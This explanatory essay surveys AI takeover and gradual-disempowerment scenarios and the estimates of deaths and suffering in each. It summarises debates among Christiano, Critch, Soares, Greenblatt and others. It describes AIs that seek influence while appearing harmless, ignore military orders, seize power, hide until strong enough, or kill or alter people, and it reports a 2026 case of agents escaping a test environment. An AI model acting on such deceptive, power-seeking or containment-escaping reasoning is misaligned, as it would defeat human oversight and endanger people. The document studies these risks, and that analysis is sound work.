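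"Going out with a bang" adds AIs that seek influence for themselves. Such an AI would do well in training, because good results are a way to gain influence, and it would be useful and look harmless for as long as that helped it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack knocks out some automated systems, and others fail in response. Once people can no longer recover from a failure on this scale, the influence-seeking AIs gain more from seizing power than from cooperating, and the result is widespread destruction.

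This looks a lot like Kasirzadeh's blackout, but besides the broken institutions and wars that her survivors face, Christiano's face capable AIs that they probably cannot get rid of. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order one day and their automated forces ignore it. He gives no dates or probabilities for any of these outcomes. He thinks a fast enough takeoff would make events look more like the sudden takeover scenario he argues against, because there would be less time to deploy AI throughout society.

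In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared handing over the world's work to AI to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. People might later regret it, but they would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop them from undoing it. On this view, people could make the decisive mistake years before anyone suffered from it.

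### An industry with no use for humans

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most specific dates. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. One possible cause is a *production web*, a group of automated companies that supply each other with everything they need and so would have no economic reason to keep people healthy as workers or customers.

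Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, describes "extinction by industrial dehumanization". Mining, construction, power generation, manufacturing and freight are useful to machines, while farming, healthcare, education and entertainment mainly serve people. If the industries that machines need can run without human workers, they can keep growing while the ones that people need shrink. Critch expects people to die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict, or all of these.

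He gives separate probabilities for this slow route and for losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems about as capable as people at most kinds of work.

| Outcome | Critch's probability | When extinction becomes unavoidable | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of an early AGI | 35% | Mostly by 2030 | Before 2040, if control is lost by 2030 |
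| Industrial dehumanisation | 50% | Mostly 2030 to 2040 | Mostly 2040 to 2050 |
| Humanity survives | 15% | Never | Not applicable |

Critch's 50 percent chance of a slow extinction is in addition to his 35 percent chance of an early loss of control. He thinks humanity has a 65 percent chance of avoiding that early loss. If it does, his figures imply that the chance of a slow extinction is 50 out of 65, or about 77 percent. These are one researcher's personal forecasts, and he does not derive them from a model.

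The slow route could involve far more suffering than the quick ones. If the population fell steadily from eight billion to zero over ten years, people would live through 40 billion person-years of decline. That is about 7,000 times the upper limit for a six-hour death like the one in *AI 2027*. Not every hour would be painful, but people would suffer through shortages and war and watch others die over a long period.

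To explain why nobody would stop this process, Critch points to *successionism*, the belief that it is acceptable for machines to replace humanity. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate an economy that excludes humans, and he thinks this minority would become more powerful as the process continued. He has met AI developers who hold such views, and from conversations with hundreds of colleagues he guesses that they make up more than 1 percent of the field and perhaps 10 percent. This guess is weak evidence about who will run the world economy, because it rests on his personal impression of one profession.

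A commenter on Critch's post argued that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The difficulty would be agreeing that extinction was coming and what to do about it, but AI could help with both over the many years of a slow decline. This is a serious problem for Critch's forecast, because polluted water and failing harvests are much easier to notice than a hidden plot. His best response is that humans can act on what they notice only if they still have some economic or political power, and by then they may have given it up.

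Another commenter doubted that a slow extinction would have time to finish, because technology advanced enough to run an economy without people could probably also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that an extinction completed within the next decade would most likely come from a loss of control, but said that his forecast runs to 2050. That longer period allows time for a slow extinction, but also gives somebody more time to use a quicker weapon first.

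### Losing power while getting richer

Losing power and suffering are separate harms. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of income falls from 60 percent to 3 percent. People's total income still rises fivefold, so they could live much better than they do now if prices stayed the same. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if prices rose so much that people struggled to afford basic needs.

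But suppose AI companies want land for data centres and solar panels, and rents rise a hundredfold along with the economy. The same share of people's income would rent only a twentieth as much land. They could respond by spending more of their income on food or by growing more on each hectare, and anyone who owned farmland would be safe as long as the law still protected their property. If none of this were enough, people would go hungry even though the economy was richer than ever.

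Kulveit and colleagues point out that goods that mainly require thinking to produce could become very cheap even as land, energy and raw materials became expensive. People could have engaging virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant states of mind while the supply chains they depended on failed. A slow decline could therefore be miserable, comfortable, or comfortable only for the people who could afford it.

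Whether a small human share of income would be bad in itself depends on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture made mostly by AI is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to correct it if it became harmful. They are more concerned about the economy, and would count humanity's inability to direct most of the world's resources as an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fell. Someone who cares mainly about death and suffering could reasonably disagree, and would then worry about relative disempowerment only as a step towards absolute disempowerment.

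### Would wealth protect people?

People who own AI companies could live on the profits after their wages disappear, but ownership may not keep them in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply from Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Those aristocrats did not starve, and some of their descendants are still rich, because the new elite respected the laws that protected their property. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues also cite, consider a future in which AI makes basic necessities unaffordable and people are too weak to defend their property.

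Ownership is also a reason to doubt Critch's production web. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate as fully as its rivals and earn as much, and its owners could then spend the profits on food, houses and doctors. Critch answers that organisations that only acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that spend on things people value.

How quickly competition squeezes people out depends on how much they cost to support. If two equally large companies each grew by 30 percent a year, but one paid out 1 percent of its wealth every year to support its human owners, that company would still have about 43 percent of their combined wealth after 30 years. After 300 years it would have less than 5 percent. Peaceful competition alone would therefore squeeze people out slowly if they were cheap to support. For people to go extinct by 2050, supporting them would have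 to be a much larger disadvantage, or companies would have to lobby, steal or fight to take what people owned.

Governments could also limit what AI may own, require human oversight or tax AI companies to support human workers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest all of these, but mostly as stopgaps. Each one sacrifices some of the wealth AI could produce, which gives companies a reason to evade it and countries a reason to abandon it. Their argument is strongest where competition is fierce. If a few governments agreed on rules and could enforce them, people could keep a comfortable share of a much larger economy without remaining economically useful.

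### Sudden steps in a slow process

Recent models suggest that gradual improvement in AI could have abrupt effects. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how companies combine human and machine workers, finds two patterns. In one, companies employ a mix of people and AI and gradually reduce the human share. In the other, each company is already all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can drive every all-human company out of business. The workers in those companies might see little change for years and then lose their jobs at almost the same time.

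*The enrichment paradox* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of human skill. The model assumes that people need some ability in order to learn more, that learning takes practice, and that people forget what they do not use. Human ability holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses, leaving people dependent on AI in a way that is hard to reverse. In the model, doing 20 percent of tasks without AI would preserve most human ability, and occasional AI failures would help by forcing people to practise.

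The paper cites some evidence for the forgetting. Doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to examine patients' bowels detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, at a 21 percent lower rate once they had to work without it. That result is worrying, but it covers only one medical skill and doesn't show whether a whole society has a threshold, or where it would be. Still, if engineers lost their skills in the same way, a blackout like Kasirzadeh's would be much harder to recover from.

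*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how individuals lose control in their everyday use of language models, and connects this to the larger process. Teams of humans and AIs will probably compete with people before AIs do so directly. If those teams win on speed and cost but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it. The paper adds that relying on an AI or deferring to it is not necessarily disempowering. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a related case, in which a person's goals stay the same but relying on AI advice reduces their power to achieve them.

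None of this work measures how close humanity is to losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed millions of human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

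Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of national income that goes to AI, how many major company decisions AI makes, and whether people can still understand new laws. Labour's share of income is the easiest to follow because economists already measure it. But it could be a late warning, because in a model where wages rise before they collapse, people may already have handed over much of the economy by the time their pay starts to fall.

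## How many people would die after a takeover, and from what?

People might survive even a complete takeover. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to humanity would kill everyone. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions, but the chance is more like 50 percent than 99 percent. He also thought Soares had poorly explained why it was not 1 percent.

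### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Soares first argues that an AI could burn plants, animals and people for energy, to think faster or to launch its space probes sooner and reach more galaxies. From memory, he puts the energy in a square metre of living matter at about ten times the sunlight that falls on it in a day. The AI might also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), which would freeze Earth even without an attack.

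A common objection is that the rest of the solar system has far more energy and material than Earth does. Soares answers that the AI could take both, since Earth's resources only have to be worth more than the effort of collecting them.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take very little of its resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for Earth in its Dyson sphere would lose only that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, which he can easily afford, but that doesn't mean he will give it to you.

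People might not be able to buy the sunlight either. An AI would gain from trading with them only if it couldn't use their land, energy and bodies to make something more useful. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented, and which are still around because some people like them.

Like Yudkowsky, Soares expects the AI to stop survivors from building a rival, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter disagreed, arguing that even several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. Another commenter suggested that the AI could destroy human technology instead, since eight billion people without computers could not build a rival any time soon. But most people depend on global supply chains, so destroying that technology could kill billions through hunger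 and disease even if the AI did not want to kill anyone.

### What would it cost to spare people?

Christiano mainly objects that Soares doesn't say how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guesses the gain is between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the resources the AI could eventually have. Most of the gain comes from speed. An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the environment people need, and Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the buildup by more like a month than a year.

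Ord's figures for how fast galaxies move out of reach support this range. A month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. A loss of one part in a trillion corresponds to a delay of about two days, and one part in a billion to about five years.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt estimates in different ways how much an AI would give up by sparing people.

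| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|
| Digital copies of people's brains | About a trillionth of its resources, possibly less |
| Living people in shelters | A delay of probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year |
| Earth's environment | A delay of probably less than a year, and less than a billionth of its resources |

Only the last of these would save the biosphere. An AI that kept people in shelters could still boil the oceans and destroy nearly all other life.

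Christiano argues that keeping humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against our survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI had preferences as varied as ours, it might use a trillionth of its resources to keep us alive.

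But a tiny fraction of the universe is still an enormous amount of material. About a third of a galaxy moves out of reach each month. If an average galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is about 33 billion stars, or four for every person alive. It is unclear whether an AI that cared slightly about people would give up four stars to save each of them.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that an AI that cared slightly about people usually wouldn't spare them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise want humanity to live but want an extra galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would set aside a billionth of its resources for people however rich it became. He added that even people who try to do the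 most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

An example from a reader on Redwood Research's website shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose that an AI loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. That many stars move out of reach in about ten minutes, so the AI would kill everyone if sparing them delayed its expansion by a month. The reader suggests that it would slow down to spare people because it values their lives far more than the solar system, but that comparison leaves out the stars it would lose during the delay.

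### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compares it to writing a system that acts like Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more detailed version of this argument. It says there are many ways to care about people, and very few of them would give people a good future. An AI might grant every wish within some energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.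 Its other preferences could also distort how it cared about us. Just as people who love nature might still remove its cruellest parasites, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to alter them first.

Soares therefore concedes more to Christiano than the title of his post suggests. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans. But he expects such an AI to replace us with a version of us that it likes better, and he counts that as killing us.

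Christiano thinks Soares is far too confident about how an advanced AI would think. He argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could come to care about the civilisation that created it for many reasons. He could accept a 50 percent chance that it would care slightly, but not a chance as low as 10 percent.

Today's language models often behave as though they care about people, which might seem to support Christiano. Soares answers that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. Even if it did care, it might care about things that usually accompany human welfare but wouldn't once it could reshape the world. A commenter replies that developers now train models to prefer some responses over others, so they are no longer just predicting text. The models' understanding of human values could also make it easier to train them to act on those values.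 *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?* includes a less hopeful reply, that an AI trained to imitate people could resemble anyone from the Buddha to Stalin.

The behaviour of these models is some evidence that training can produce at least the appearance of kindness. It is weak evidence about how a model would behave in a takeover, because nobody has seen what one does once people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

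An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it expected something in return. Greenblatt gives this possibility somewhat more weight than kindness. The AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. Or it might engage in *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same. Christiano adds that people could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has taken over, and reward it if it treats humans kindly. An AI that had actually taken over would then have some reason to treat humans kindly, in case it was in a simulation.

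Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he has never been convinced by the kind of acausal cooperation Christiano mentions. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist or what they would pay for. They might accept a stored copy of humanity, in which case the AI would have no reason to keep anyone's body alive.

### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

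Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of the people alive at the time would die. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Like Christiano, he doubts that the exact death toll should change many decisions.

He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, which is long enough to include humanity slowly dying out because people can no longer have children. He counts some forced alterations as death, such as rewiring someone's brain so that they become an extremely different person or would consider the change as bad as dying. He also counts scanning people's brains and running them as software, unless they agree or would accept it on reflection. His estimated death toll could therefore include people whose bodies are still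 alive.

He considers three causes of death: industrial expansion that makes Earth uninhabitable, the takeover itself, and an active wish to kill or alter people. Industrial expansion contributes most to his estimate of extinction risk. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone would give it something in return.

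He then allows a 20 percent chance that a small reason would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay costs it much more than the lost galaxies do. It might be racing other AIs and unable to agree with them to slow down. It might also never get around to such a low priority, as people and organisations often fail to do. The chance that a small reason exists and is enough is therefore

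*0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70 percent.*

Greenblatt also sees a 30 percent chance that the AI has a strong enough reason to keep people alive to justify using more than a thousandth of its resources. This would probably overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15 percent, which raises the result to 72 percent. Some AIs also might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 75 percent chance that most people escape death from industrial expansion and a 25 percent chance that a large share of people die, including a 15 percent chance that everyone does.

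| Cause | Chance that many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for deaths from the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill or harm people. Training constantly involves people, so it could leave an AI with some strange goal about them, but he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. An AI might also carry out a threat by harming people in ways that could be worse for them than death.

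The extinction column adds up to 24 percent, or roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he estimates that 35 percent of people die on average. Expected fatalities are therefore

*25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%, or about half.*

He doesn't show how he gets the 35 percent, but his other figures come close to it. They imply that if humanity avoids extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16 percent of people on average and the takeover kills about 21 percent. An AI's active wish to kill people adds perhaps another 3 percent. The chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64 percent, so about 36 percent of people die.

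The average of 50 percent combines takeovers that kill everyone with takeovers that kill almost nobody, so it is not a prediction that half of humanity would die. Everyone dies in one case out of four. In the rest, the average is about 2.8 billion deaths out of eight billion people.

In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from roughly 25 percent to 35 percent. He put the chance of something close to extinction at 25 percent. If that estimate also covers only industrial expansion, his overall estimate for extinction would rise to about a third.

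The estimate depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that an AI would have even a small reason to spare people. The reader on Redwood Research's website who proposed the points example put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If it is 12 percent and nothing else changes, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity rises from about 25 percent to 90 percent. If it is 50 percent, the result is 57 percent. Small disagreements about how much an AI would give up by sparing people matter much less.

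*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates the risks from AGI without relying on arguments about AI psychology, using comparisons such as corporations and the effects of human intelligence on the world. Depending on how these comparisons are weighted, the average chance is 16 to 26 percent that AGI would control the resources people control now, and about 0.03 to 4 percent that it would cause human extinction by 2070. It is uncertain how well the comparisons apply to a superintelligence, because all the things AGI is compared with need people.

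### Why does another estimate reach 89 percent?

Levin responds to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* and gives a much higher estimate of expected fatalities after a takeover, about 89 percent. He thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone.

| Outcome of building superintelligence | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny number of people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
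| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

Levin argues that people would fight back if an AI's industry were boiling the oceans, and would either win early or provoke the AI into exterminating them. He also notes that societies often cope with damage until their defences fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. For example, hospitals keep a pandemic's death toll down until they have more patients than they can treat. He draws a comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate share.

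These arguments are a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill billions by accident and then leave the rest alone, but they don't show whether few deaths or extinction would be more likely. An AI with secure control could move people into shelters before it damaged the environment, in which case few might die. Wars and pandemics, unlike plane crashes, usually kill some people and spare others.

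Levin and Greenblatt also disagree about how an AI would make decisions. Greenblatt mostly imagines an AI that weighs the little it would lose by sparing people against its reasons to spare them. Levin thinks AI is prone to behaving irrationally, and points out that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar problems might kill everyone even if it lost a lot and endangered itself by doing so.

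Part of the gap may come from what counts as a takeover. Levin's 89 percent matches his table if takeovers are only the 37 percent of cases in which more than 1 percent of people die, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle row:

*(29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%.*

This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt includes in his average. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in Levin's last row, his expected fatalities would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70 percent.

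### When and how would people die?

Greenblatt says little about how long each cause would take to kill people. The table below uses his three causes, but the phases, kinds of death and durations are inferences from how each cause would work.

| Cause | Likely phase | Likely kinds of death | Possible length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | Mostly the overt phase | War, engineered disease, and hunger after supplies fail | Hours to years |
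| Industrial expansion | Aftermath | Heat, cold, hunger and loss of clean air or water | Months to decades |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | Mostly the aftermath | Deliberate killing or forced alteration | Unknown |

Failed takeover attempts could also kill people before the final one begins. The destruction of power grids and supply chains could keep killing people well after the fighting ends, since survivors might run out of food or medicine.

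If industrial expansion kills people, how long it takes depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. Christiano considers damage to the climate a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere, and waste heat can be used to roughly estimate the timing. Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much energy from the Sun as people use. Suppose an AI started by using as much energy as people use today and kept doubling that amount, with a source such as nuclear fusion that adds heat to the planet. In a simple calculation, Earth's average temperature would be about 6°C higher after nine doublings and nearly 40°C higher after twelve.

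If each doubling took a year, the planet would get steadily hotter for nine years and become almost entirely uninhabitable over the next three. If each took a month, all of this could happen in about a year. The oceans would absorb much of the heat at first, so temperatures would lag behind, especially in the faster case. Crop failure would probably kill many people before the heat did. An AI that cared slightly about people would have to build shelters or slow down before then.

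### Why might weaker AIs kill more people?

Christiano and Greenblatt expect less powerful AIs to kill more people during a takeover. Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humanity almost harmless for much less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might not be able to. It could threaten people to make them back down, then carry out its threats when they refused. Killing people might also be its only way to be sure they were harmless.

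Greenblatt adds that failed attempts to seize power could kill many people too. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from releasing a pandemic, and each would have to worry that another might strike first. A commenter suggested that an AI in this position might trigger a nuclear war once it had just enough robots and factories to rebuild. Greenblatt thought nuclear war would probably kill well under half of humanity.

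Competition among AIs could also make people's resources more valuable. Growing a few days faster hardly changes the total resources available to all AIs, but it could decide which of them wins a war. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage.

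Human coups give some reason to expect fewer deaths. Greenblatt notes that they usually kill only a small share of a country's people, and that avoiding bloodshed often helps the plotters. Commenters objected that coup leaders fear foreign sanctions and want people to rule over, whereas an AI would need neither trade nor subjects. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could still provoke a stronger response from people, while an AI that waited could keep gaining power. He thinks the killing at the end of *AI 2027*, for example, made almost no difference to whether the takeover succeeded.

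A weak enough AI would still depend on human workers, so killing too many of them would threaten its own survival. The death toll during a takeover might therefore be highest for AIs of intermediate strength, which can survive without most people but cannot easily control them. A much stronger AI might seize power without killing anyone, then kill everyone later when its industry made Earth uninhabitable.

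## Would a weaker AI cause more suffering than a stronger one?

The capability level at which an AI would kill the most people may differ from the level at which it would cause the most suffering. Suppose a misaligned AI rebels and wins, and everyone eventually dies. Arguably, people would suffer more if the AI had been only just strong enough to win.

### Cruder weapons and a use for people

A far superhuman AI could choose the fastest plan available, and most people might die within hours or days, before they understood what was happening. An AI barely able to kill humanity would have no plan that fast, so it would have to wear people down with means such as blackouts, disease and ordinary weapons, and the open attack could last for years.

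A weak AI might also need people. Humans keep farm animals because that is the cheapest way to get meat, milk and leather, and they can make the animals suffer without hating them. Similarly, an AI that couldn't build good enough robots might keep people as workers, and one that couldn't simulate a human body might experiment on them. A much stronger AI could build the robots and run the simulations, so it would have no use for people.

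Training could also leave an AI with a distorted interest in people, much as humans are fond of dogs but have bred some into shapes that cause chronic pain. A strong AI might satisfy this interest with artificial substitutes, while a weak one would have to use real people.

If all this is right, there is a dangerous middle range of capability in which an AI could defeat humanity, but only slowly and while still needing people. This would give someone who expects alignment to fail eventually another reason to delay the failure, because an AI above that range would cause less suffering if it rebelled.

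The comparison with farming supports only part of this. Better technology freed most working horses, but it also made factory farming possible, and people now raise far more animals that way than they did a century ago. A substitute also doesn't always end the demand for the original. Most people who want a dog want a real one, even though robot dogs exist. An AI might likewise want actual humans, no matter how capable it became, and any substitutes it built might be able to suffer too.

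The point about speed is more convincing, but even if the AI won quickly, people wouldn't necessarily die quickly, because its industry could still take years to make Earth uninhabitable.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue for nearly the opposite advice about delay. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would climb higher before falling and die instead of breaking a few bones.

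The version for AI has four premises:

1. An AI will at some point fail badly. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

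It follows that we shouldn't adopt those safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

The first premise is the obvious one to reject, but they doubt that safety can keep up with the danger. Safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, and preventing harm takes much more precision than causing it, just as hitting a bullseye is harder than hitting a wall. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came.

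These are good reasons to think failure is likely. They don't make it certain, but the argument can hold despite some doubt. If a later failure would be ten times as bad as one now, a measure that postpones failure is worth adopting only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of preventing it altogether.

That calculation assumes that an early failure prevents a later, bigger one, as a broken ankle sends a climber home. But AI developers might carry on and have the bigger failure as well. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should save it, even though this makes the first attack larger.

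They reply that, unlike these attacks, an AI catastrophe isn't certain, and that an early disaster might make later ones less likely. They add that AI that seems safe attracts more funding, which could bring the final catastrophe forward. Both replies depend on how people respond to success and failure, which is hard to settle with an analogy.

Some measures also make a failure less harmful. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such measures could be a good idea, because a fall from higher up might then do less damage. They are more sceptical of measures that only limit the damage, because these could also change when failures happen, and delaying one failure could add more harm than bringing another forward would prevent.

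In the climber argument, Cappelen and colleagues count every kind of harm and expect it to keep growing as AI becomes more powerful. The argument about weak AIs is only about suffering, which is expected to fall once the AI is strong enough to win quickly. It also starts from the assumption that humanity loses, while Cappelen and colleagues assume a failure that kills at least 10,000 people, which humanity might survive.

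Both could therefore be right at different levels of capability. Cappelen and colleagues note that once a fall is high enough to kill the climber, extra height makes it no worse. If AI harm also had a maximum, their argument would apply only until AI could cause that much harm. They aren't sure there is a maximum, because an AI could torture people forever instead of killing them. But if extinction is the worst that can happen, delay makes a failure worse until AI is able to kill everyone, and further delay might then make their deaths quicker.

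### Counting the attempts that fail

An AI that is barely strong enough to win will often lose. The table compares three hypothetical AIs that each try to take over a world of eight billion people. Severity is the share of time people spend in severe suffering. For simplicity, everyone stays alive until the conflict ends.

| | Weak AI | Middling AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
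| Conflict if it wins | 10 years at 50% severity | 2 years at 50% severity | 1 week at 100% severity |
| Suffering if it wins (person-years) | 40 billion | 8 billion | 0.15 billion |
| Conflict if it fails | 1 week at 5% severity | 1 year at 25% severity | 1 year at 25% severity |
| Suffering if it fails (person-years) | 0.008 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Expected suffering (person-years) | 0.05 billion | 5 billion | 0.17 billion |

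The last row weights each outcome by its probability:

*expected suffering = (chance of winning × suffering if it wins) + (chance of failing × suffering if it fails).*

Among AIs that win, the weak one causes about 260 times as much suffering as the strong one. If we also count failed attempts, the weak AI causes the least suffering of the three because it hardly ever wins, and the middling AI causes the most.

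The ranking is sensitive to the weak AI's chance of winning. Above about 0.4 percent, the weak AI would again cause more expected suffering than the strong one, and above about 12.5 percent, it would cause the most of the three.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives rough guesses of how steeply the risk rises. If a company made no special effort against misalignment, AIs that tripled the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of takeover. The figure is 5 percent for AIs that made research ten times faster and 25 percent for AIs just able to automate it fully. These estimates reflect how likely the AI is to be misaligned and how much access people give it, as well as its chance of winning a fight, but they support the assumption that weak AIs are much less likely to take over.

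In the invented example, delaying a rebellion reduces expected suffering only if the delay lasts long enough. Postponing it from the weak level to the middling one multiplies the expected suffering by about 100. Postponing it from the middling level to the strong one divides the suffering by about 30, but raises humanity's chance of losing from 50 to 99 percent. If every AI that won killed everyone, that would add almost four billion expected deaths. Few people would accept that trade, so the argument about weak AIs is a reason to delay failure only for someone who thinks humanity would lose anyway.

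### An AI that wants suffering, or grows after it wins

All of this assumes that suffering is a side effect. If an AI wanted people to suffer, greater capability wouldn't reduce the suffering it caused. A weak AI with that goal could become strong after it won, and then cause far more suffering than the war had. A strong AI would be more dangerous because it would be more likely to win.

An AI with ordinary goals could also become more capable after its victory, which would shorten the time it needed people. Suppose it kept a billion workers until it could build robots to replace them. They would work half a billion person-years in total if that took six months, and 20 billion if it took 20 years. How long the AI depends on human workers may therefore matter more than how capable it was when it rebelled. A fast takeoff would shorten that period, unless the war had destroyed the chip factories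 and power stations the AI needed to improve.

A weak AI that expected to probably lose might hide and wait, as Yudkowsky expects. If so, early rebellions would come mainly from AIs that found waiting too risky or didn't plan far ahead.

### What a failed attempt is worth

A failed attempt that prompts people to prevent later ones is called a *warning shot*. In the invented example, suppose the weak AI rebels first, and the strong AI rebels later unless the weak one's failure leads people to prevent it. If only suffering counts, the early rebellion is worth having when the chance of prevention is more than about 28 percent. If the later rebel would be the middling AI instead, a chance of about 1 percent is enough.

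Counting deaths instead of suffering gives a very different answer. Suppose the weak AI's failed rebellion kills a million people and any AI that wins kills everyone. The early rebellion would then save lives on average if it had even a one in 7,000 chance of preventing the strong AI's attack.

However, a small failure might be too easy to ignore. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that only a large first disaster would persuade people to stop for good. They call this "somewhat naive", but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

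### The 2026 breaches

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about how people respond to AI incidents. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

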